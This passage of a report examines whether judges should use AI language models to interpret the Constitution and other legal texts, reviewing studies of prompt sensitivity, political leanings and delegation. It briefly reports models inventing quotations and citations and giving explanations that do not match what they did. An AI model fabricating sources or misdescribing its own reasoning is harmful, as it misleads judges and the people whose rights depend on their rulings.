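
The prompts in the 2024 test differed in legal content, so a different answer could be appropriate. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, tested changes to the prompt that should not affect the answer. They used 138 insurance scenarios much like the trampoline case that led Judge Newsom to consult ChatGPT, and asked 15 models whether ordinary English speakers would consider the loss covered. Each question came in nine forms. Some reversed "yes or no" to "no or yes", and others asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement.

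Out of 2,070 combinations of model and scenario, only nine produced the same verdict on all nine forms of the question. This makes the models look worse than they were. Several forms contained awkward negatives that also confuse people, such as asking whether one disagrees that John is not covered. Most of the models were small, and some had no training beyond raw text. Three gave the same verdict in all 138 scenarios when asked the plain yes-or-no question. GPT-4, the strongest model in the study, gave the same verdict on all nine forms in only five scenarios, but it did so on at least seven forms in 125 of the 138.

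Purushothama and colleagues also compared the models' answers with those of more than 1,300 Americans. GPT-4 again did best, predicting the majority view 83 percent of the time when asked the plain yes-or-no question and after the researchers had calibrated its scores against the human answers. Always answering "covered" would have been right 61 percent of the time. The researchers consider an error rate of one in six too high for a tool that courts might rely on.

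*Generative Gap Filling* (2026) reanalyzes data from the legal scholar Jonathan Choi and reports results more favorable to the models. GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro missed the average human answer by about 20 to 24 percentage points, while a typical individual missed it by 21 to 23. On this measure, asking one of these models was about as good as asking one person. A judge who would otherwise rely on private intuition therefore loses little by asking a model, but the model's answer falls well short of the survey of ordinary speakers that Newsom hoped it could replace.

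Both studies concern the everyday meaning of words, mostly in contracts. Constitutional questions also involve disputes over history, precedent and method, so there is no reason to expect steadier answers to them, but neither study measured this.

### Differences in what models do by default

A judge who doesn't tell a model which method to use relies on its default. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, tested GPT-4o's default behavior with an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 federal judges. It simulates an appeal in an international war crimes case and varies how sympathetic the defendant appears and whether the lower court's decision fits precedent. The judges responded to sympathy, while GPT-4o responded to precedent, as law students had. Prompts can sway a model too easily, but none of the several prompting techniques Posner and Saran tried made GPT-4o behave more like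 the human judges.

The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports on an April 2026 lecture in which Posner described a follow-up experiment. Human judges and AI models had to decide which jurisdiction's law governed a dispute. The judges were inconsistent and sometimes made mistakes, while the models applied the rules with complete consistency and no errors. Posner was not sure this was a virtue, since law students also apply rules rigidly and few people would want them as judges. He thinks models learn the "official story" of law from published opinions, which leave out much of what influences judges' decisions.

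Neither experiment involved the Constitution, and both gave the models a rule or precedent to follow. The results are encouraging for the routine work of courts, but they do not show how models would handle the hard cases that concern Coan and Surden.

Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared defaults more broadly in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, asking 40 models to act as a Supreme Court justice and choose a side in 1,749 cases from 2006 to 2026. They then placed the models and the 16 justices who served in that period on one scale, estimated from who voted with whom. The cases covered the Court's whole docket, and the justices' individual votes were available for 1,444 of them.

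Every model the researchers placed on the scale landed to the left of Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Anthony Kennedy, the moderate conservatives. GPT-5.4 Mini and Qwen 3.5 35B were among those nearest the center, and a few small models fell to the left of Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson. One of these small models, Llama 3.2 1B, often changed its answer when the researchers shuffled the options, so its position may reflect noise more than political leaning. Most models agreed with Democratic and Republican appointees at similar rates, largely because so many of the Court's decisions are unanimous or nearly so. The researchers left eight models off the published scale because they chose neither side in more than half the cases.

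A justice choosing between these models would thus be choosing between different voting patterns, and none of the models would have given reliably conservative results without special instructions. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus agreed in 2024, so their answers did not reveal this variation.

Aldahoul and colleagues also tested how much rephrasing the instruction changed models' answers to survey questions about public policy. Agreement between the new and original answers was about 0.7, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They conclude that a model's political position hardly depends on phrasing. That is true of its average position across many questions, but individual answers still changed, which matters for a court because it needs an answer to one question at a time.

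For three families of models, they compared the version trained only on raw text with the fine-tuned version. On the survey questions, the raw versions were mostly near the political center, and all three fine-tuned versions moved toward the answers of strong Democrats. Much of the lean therefore seems to come from fine-tuning. The comparison used only policy surveys, so whether fine-tuning similarly shifts a model's votes in constitutional cases remains to be tested.

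## What do the authors advise judges, lawyers and officials to do?

Although models' answers can be unstable, Coan and Surden do not conclude that courts should avoid using models. They think a model's value depends on the task and the court, and they go through possible uses from the most modest, such as work that a search engine or a junior colleague might do, to the most ambitious, which is deciding the case.

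### Research, criticism and editing

In the modest uses, the judge makes every decision and the model supplies information or comments. Coan and Surden asked GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus for a 150-word summary of public employees' free speech rights, and found both answers clear and accurate, though GPT-4o's left out several important nuances. A judge could also have a model condense several dozen briefs from outside groups into bullet points and then choose which to read closely. A law clerk could ask for criticism of a difficult passage in a draft opinion. Coan and Surden thought the models of mid-2024 were probably no better at editing than a typical federal clerk, but human colleagues are busy and sometimes unavailable. The models also tended to invent quotations and citations.

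Coan and Surden think these uses raise no difficult theoretical questions and need only the care that any research aid needs. Researchers have since used such tools for much larger jobs. Ho and Martin describe the Statutory Research Assistant (STARA), which Stanford's RegLab built to search whole legal codes. In a 2010 case on the removal of federal officials, Justice Stephen Breyer attached to his dissent a 43-page survey of offices the ruling might affect. In less than an hour, STARA found 93 percent of the protected agency heads he listed and at least eight more who plausibly met his criteria. One of the additions was the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, whose protection from removal the Court struck down about a decade later.

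Ho and Martin also had Claude Fable 5 study the public comments on a White House council's decision to withdraw its environmental regulations. In 18 minutes the model wrote a useful memo with precise citations, but it retrieved only the top ten results of each search from a file of 88,800 comments. A judge who read only the memo could miss an objection that a single group had raised. The conservation thesis implies that choosing which arguments reach the judge can also involve value judgment, so research is less neutral than Coan and Surden suggest.

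### Drafting and the comparison with law clerks

When a model drafts an opinion, the judge still decides the case, gives detailed instructions, and checks and edits the result. Mistakes matter more here because an opinion binds the parties and, on appeal, guides later courts. Coan and Surden had no doubt that the models of mid-2024 could write well enough. They gave Claude 3 Opus an outline and an introduction written by a person, and had a 10,000-word essay in about six hours. They strongly suspected that a respected law review would have accepted it after they added citations and edited it for a few more hours. Writing it themselves would have taken about two weeks.

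Coan and Surden see no important difference between a model's draft and a law clerk's. Judges already sign opinions that clerks write, often from less detailed instructions than a careful user would give a model. In both cases, they argue, the judge needs to exercise genuinely independent judgment over the instructions and the final text.

The comparison between a model and a law clerk is fair on authorship but weaker on checking. A judge can ask her clerk why he left out a precedent and expect his answer to bear some relation to what he did. Coan and Surden warn that a model's explanation may bear no relation to what it did. Models also make mistakes that a clerk rarely would. Ho and Martin report that two federal judges acknowledged that their staff had used AI to draft orders containing fabrications. One judge's order attributed invented quotations to the defendants and described motions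 to dismiss as denied when the courts had granted them. In both chambers, the judge relied on staff who used a model, and nobody caught the errors in time.

Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein raise a deeper objection in *Generative Misinterpretation*. They call a judge's written opinion "a kind of proof of work", because readers take its reasoning as evidence that someone reached the conclusion competently and in good faith. A model can produce equally persuasive text without anyone having done that reasoning. The objection partly applies to opinions written by clerks too, though a clerk usually has to read the cases to write the draft. It is weakest when the judge has already worked out the reasons and the model only puts them into words, which is close to the use that Coan and Surden defend.

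### Handing over one step or the whole decision

Coan and Surden divide a constitutional decision into four steps. The judge chooses a method of interpretation, consults the sources that method makes relevant, works out what the provision means, and applies that meaning to the facts. In a "focused query", the judge gives one step to an AI model and does the others. Coan and Surden think judges are most likely to hand over the second step, for example by asking what a clause originally meant, though the judge still has to frame the question. An originalist might treat the answer as settling the clause's meaning, while a judge who weighs several kinds of argument would consider it alongside precedent and historical practice.

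In limited delegation, a justice chooses the interpretive method and asks an AI model to apply it. For example, the justice might ask whether the Constitution's original meaning allows a state to convict someone with an eight-member jury. Coan and Surden think this could appeal to sincere originalists if models came to handle historical evidence better than the best human analysts.

In comprehensive delegation, the judge decides little beyond whether to delegate, how to word the request, which documents to include and, if the answer is only advisory, whether to reject it. In 2024 Coan and Surden doubted that judges were delegating decisions in either way to any meaningful extent, and thought that doing so openly was still too large a symbolic step. But they predicted that the temptation to let models decide some routine matters would become "irresistible", and that the practice would probably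 start informally, behind "a fig leaf of independent human judgment". That prediction creates a problem for their comparison with law clerks, because they approve of drafting by a model only if the judge's review is genuine, and outsiders usually cannot tell whether it was.

### Busy courts and routine questions

The Supreme Court decides fewer than seventy cases a year, and each justice writes perhaps fifteen opinions with the help of four clerks. Coan and Surden thought a justice working under these conditions would very likely outperform the best models of mid-2024 on most focused questions. The justices also have strong views on interpretation and little reason to give up their power. A trial judge, by contrast, may face a new constitutional question in one of two dozen pretrial motions in a single criminal case. Federal appeals judges already give little attention to a large share of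 their cases, which are decided through summary procedures. In these courts, the work a model might do is otherwise done by people with little time for it.

Lower-court judges must also follow Supreme Court precedent, which leaves them less to disagree about, so a model is more likely to reach the result most judges would. *When (and How) Should Courts Use AI?*, a blog post by Surden and Coan (2024), adds that lower-court rulings matter less to the legal system as a whole. A federal trial court's decision sets no precedent, and an appeals court's decision governs only one region. But the stakes for the person in the case can be very high, for example when a prisoner claims the police obtained a confession illegally.

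This approach also needs a way to tell routine cases from hard ones. In their Lawfare essay, Coan and Surden call for "robust frameworks" to do this but do not offer one. Any framework would have to define how determinate a case must be to count as routine. Sorting mistakes would also be hard to notice, because a court would give less attention to a case it had labeled routine.

As a partial solution, Grimmelmann and colleagues suggest using models for tasks with answers a court can check. A court could test a model on a set of contracts to see how reliably it finds clauses that fix where a lawsuit must take place, or on past filings to see whether it catches procedural defects. The court would then know the error rate before relying on the model, and could keep measuring it. Courts can't test models this way on contested legal terms, because there are no agreed right answers.

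Coan and Surden worry less about lawyers than about judges and government administrators, because a lawyer's reading of the Constitution is only a prediction or an argument, while a judge's or administrator's can directly affect someone's rights. Lawyers can use models for research and drafting, but a lawyer who signs a brief implies that its contents are truthful and legally plausible. Many government offices, like the busy courts, have heavy caseloads and few resources. Private citizens and officials without legal training can get good general information from a model, but they often don't know enough to ask the right follow-up questions. Coan and Surden therefore recommend that they use models for simple, low-stakes questions and consult a lawyer for complex, high-stakes ones.

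### The best practices and their limits

Coan and Surden want anyone who uses a model for consequential legal work to have "AI literacy", meaning enough knowledge of how models work and fail to use their answers responsibly. They gave this advice in mid-2024 and expected parts of it to change:

- Use the most capable model available, and know which one it is. Coan and Surden had met several people who dismissed the technology after unknowingly using a weaker free model.
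- Supply the relevant legal texts, such as the statute, the precedents and the parties' briefs.
- Ask the question in several ways to see whether the wording changes the answer.
- Ask for competing perspectives. When Coan and Surden did this with the question about the governor and the Third Amendment, both models described several readings instead of giving one confident answer.
- Ask the model to state the value, policy and legal assumptions behind its answer.
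- Check the output before relying on it for anything important.
- Choose tasks that models do reliably, such as summarizing documents and answering questions about them.

Giving a model more text can make its answer more accurate, but can also bias it. Coan and Surden mention legal research products that find and add the relevant texts automatically. Choosing such a product can now conflict with the advice to use the most capable model. Ho and Martin report that a Westlaw AI tool asked to list all federal crimes found less than half as many provisions as Google's Gemini Deep Research and invented 121. In August 2026 they compared answers about ten states' open-meeting laws, and Claude Fable 5 did substantially better than the Westlaw tool on at least seven.

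Asking a model the same question in several ways shows whether its answer is unstable, but not which answer to prefer. Suppose a judge tries five wordings, and the model's answer favors upholding the law under three and striking it down under two. If the judge follows the majority, the result depends on which wordings the judge chose, so the judge still has to resolve the disagreement on other grounds. Even five matching answers could all reflect the same default from the model's training.

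It also gives a judge more answers to pick from. Pruss and Allen (2025), in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, warn against "LLM-shopping", in which judges choose the model or prompt that supports the result they want. They compare it to shopping among dictionaries and cite a Florida judge who struck down the federal mask mandate for public transportation in 2022 after choosing between two dictionary senses of "sanitation". Requiring judges to publish every prompt and answer would make LLM-shopping harder, but Coan and Surden's best practices do not include this requirement.

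Coan and Surden say models are fairly good at identifying assumptions in their own answers when asked, but acknowledge that the resulting lists do not describe the process that produced the answers. If a list includes a literal reading of "soldier", a judge can consider whether that reading is right. She cannot infer that the listed assumptions were the only influences on the answer.

The advice to seek competing perspectives fits the conservation thesis best, because the judge can see the options and has to choose between them. Grimmelman and colleagues endorse this use and cite Coan and Surden for it. They compare it to tossing a coin and noticing whether the result is disappointing, which can be informative even if the coin is biased. But they warn against assuming the better-argued side is correct, because a model's argument for one side may be more persuasive for arbitrary reasons.

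Anyone checking a model's output should also check the question for errors. When Ho and Martin gave a model questions based on the TikTok case, one question misstated what an earlier case had held. The model did not correct the error and based its answer on it.

### Critics who would allow less

Grimmelmann and colleagues argue that language models are "not yet fit for use in judicial chambers" as interpreters of legal texts. They describe a reliability gap, in which small changes to the prompt, the model or its settings can reverse an answer, and an epistemic gap, in which even a perfectly consistent method may measure the wrong thing. For example, a large, careful survey asking breakfast cereal buyers for the temperature of the sun would measure only their beliefs about it. Asking a model the same question in many ways helps with the reliability gap but not the epistemic one.

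Coan and Surden would let litigants offer a model's output as evidence, because the other side could then challenge it. An opposing lawyer could ask why the expert used Claude and not ChatGPT, or why the prompt left out the parties' names. Nobody can ask a judge such questions when she consults a model privately. They cite consumer surveys in trademark cases as an example of how an empirical method gained acceptance. Experts developed standard methods for these surveys over many years, and courts still treat the results as only one piece of evidence.

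This proposal gives the parties a way to contest how the question was framed, which Coan and Surden's advice does not. But hiring experts to argue over prompts would be expensive and slow, and the courts where Coan and Surden see the most promise are short of time and money. The two articles also disagree less than they seem to, since both accept models as a source of counterarguments and as an aid in routine work. They differ mainly on whether a judge may rely on a model's answer about meaning before anyone has shown that such answers are valid.

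Pruss and Allen reject the promise that models will make judging objective, citing Coan and Surden's point that models shift bias without removing it. Pruss and Allen concede that if every judge had to use the same model and prompting method, rulings might become more consistent and depend less on each judge's leanings. The remaining bias would come from sources such as the training data and the developers' design choices. If a rule said "no vehicles in the park", they would let a judge treat a model's account of what "vehicle" means as flawed evidence, much like a dictionary entry. But they would never let a model answer the core question in a case, such as whether a parent with a stroller broke that rule.

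Pruss and Allen mainly object that the Constitution gives the decision to courts. Even if a model could predict exactly what the public would say, they argue, a judge who adopted the prediction would be replacing her decision with an opinion poll. A textualist could reply that if the law makes ordinary understanding the test, following that understanding is applying the law. Pruss and Allen answer that "ordinary meaning" refers to what a reasonable reader would understand, and deciding what is reasonable takes judgment. Their argument would rule out comprehensive delegation even in easy cases, where Coan and Surden are open to it. Coan and Surden expressly set aside whether human judging has moral importance of its own, so they do not answer this objection.

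### What courts do now

Ho and Martin cite a 2026 survey of 112 federal judges in which more than 60 percent had used at least one AI tool in their work, though only 22 percent used AI weekly or daily. About 20 percent formally prohibited it in their chambers, 18 percent discouraged it, and nearly a quarter had no official policy. The judges were more likely to use products made for legal work than general-purpose systems such as Claude or ChatGPT. These figures cover AI use of any kind, so they do not show how many judges ask a model what a legal text means.

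In July 2025 a task force at the federal courts' administrative office issued interim guidance on using, buying and securing AI tools. According to Ho and Martin, it cautions judges against delegating core judicial functions. The guidance is not public, so litigants cannot check what it allows. California's statewide rule lets each court decide whether to ban generative AI. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that the judiciary's work on AI rules has stalled over the burden on litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking and the difficulty of defining AI, and that officials were moving toward shelving a prominent part of it.

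Some courts are trying more ambitious tools. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County, the largest trial court in the country, is working with a company called Learned Hand to explore how AI can support judges from the filing of a case through drafting. According to LawNext's *Learned Hand's Shlomo Klapper on Why Courts Are the Next Frontier* (2026), the company is building tools that organize case materials, flag lawyers' misleading arguments, and draft memos and orders. Coan and Surden expected models to help most in busy trial courts. But a tool that flags misleading arguments also influences what the judge thinks of each side before she decides, so she would need to check its warnings as carefully as its drafts.

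Ho and Martin find the usual options for courts unsatisfactory. Banning AI leaves judges less able to evaluate the AI that litigants use, and may not stop a clerk from using a model on a personal device. Judges who use personal accounts could expose their private deliberations, possibly even to an AI company with a case before them. Relying only on the established legal publishers means using tools that have often performed worse. A court could build its own model, as South Korea's Supreme Court is doing for sentencing at a cost of more than $7 million, but Ho and Martin doubt that US courts have the technical staff.

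Ho and Martin recommend a secure "playground" that the judiciary would run itself. Judges could put the same question to several leading models, at first using only public records, and inspect each model's sources and intermediate steps. The system would record which model and version gave each answer, because an update might make the answer impossible to reproduce. Stanford runs a similar service for nearly 40,000 people with one or two full-time engineers and some part-time and contract help. For the courts, Ho and Martin would add contracts that forbid AI companies from keeping judges' prompts or training models on them.
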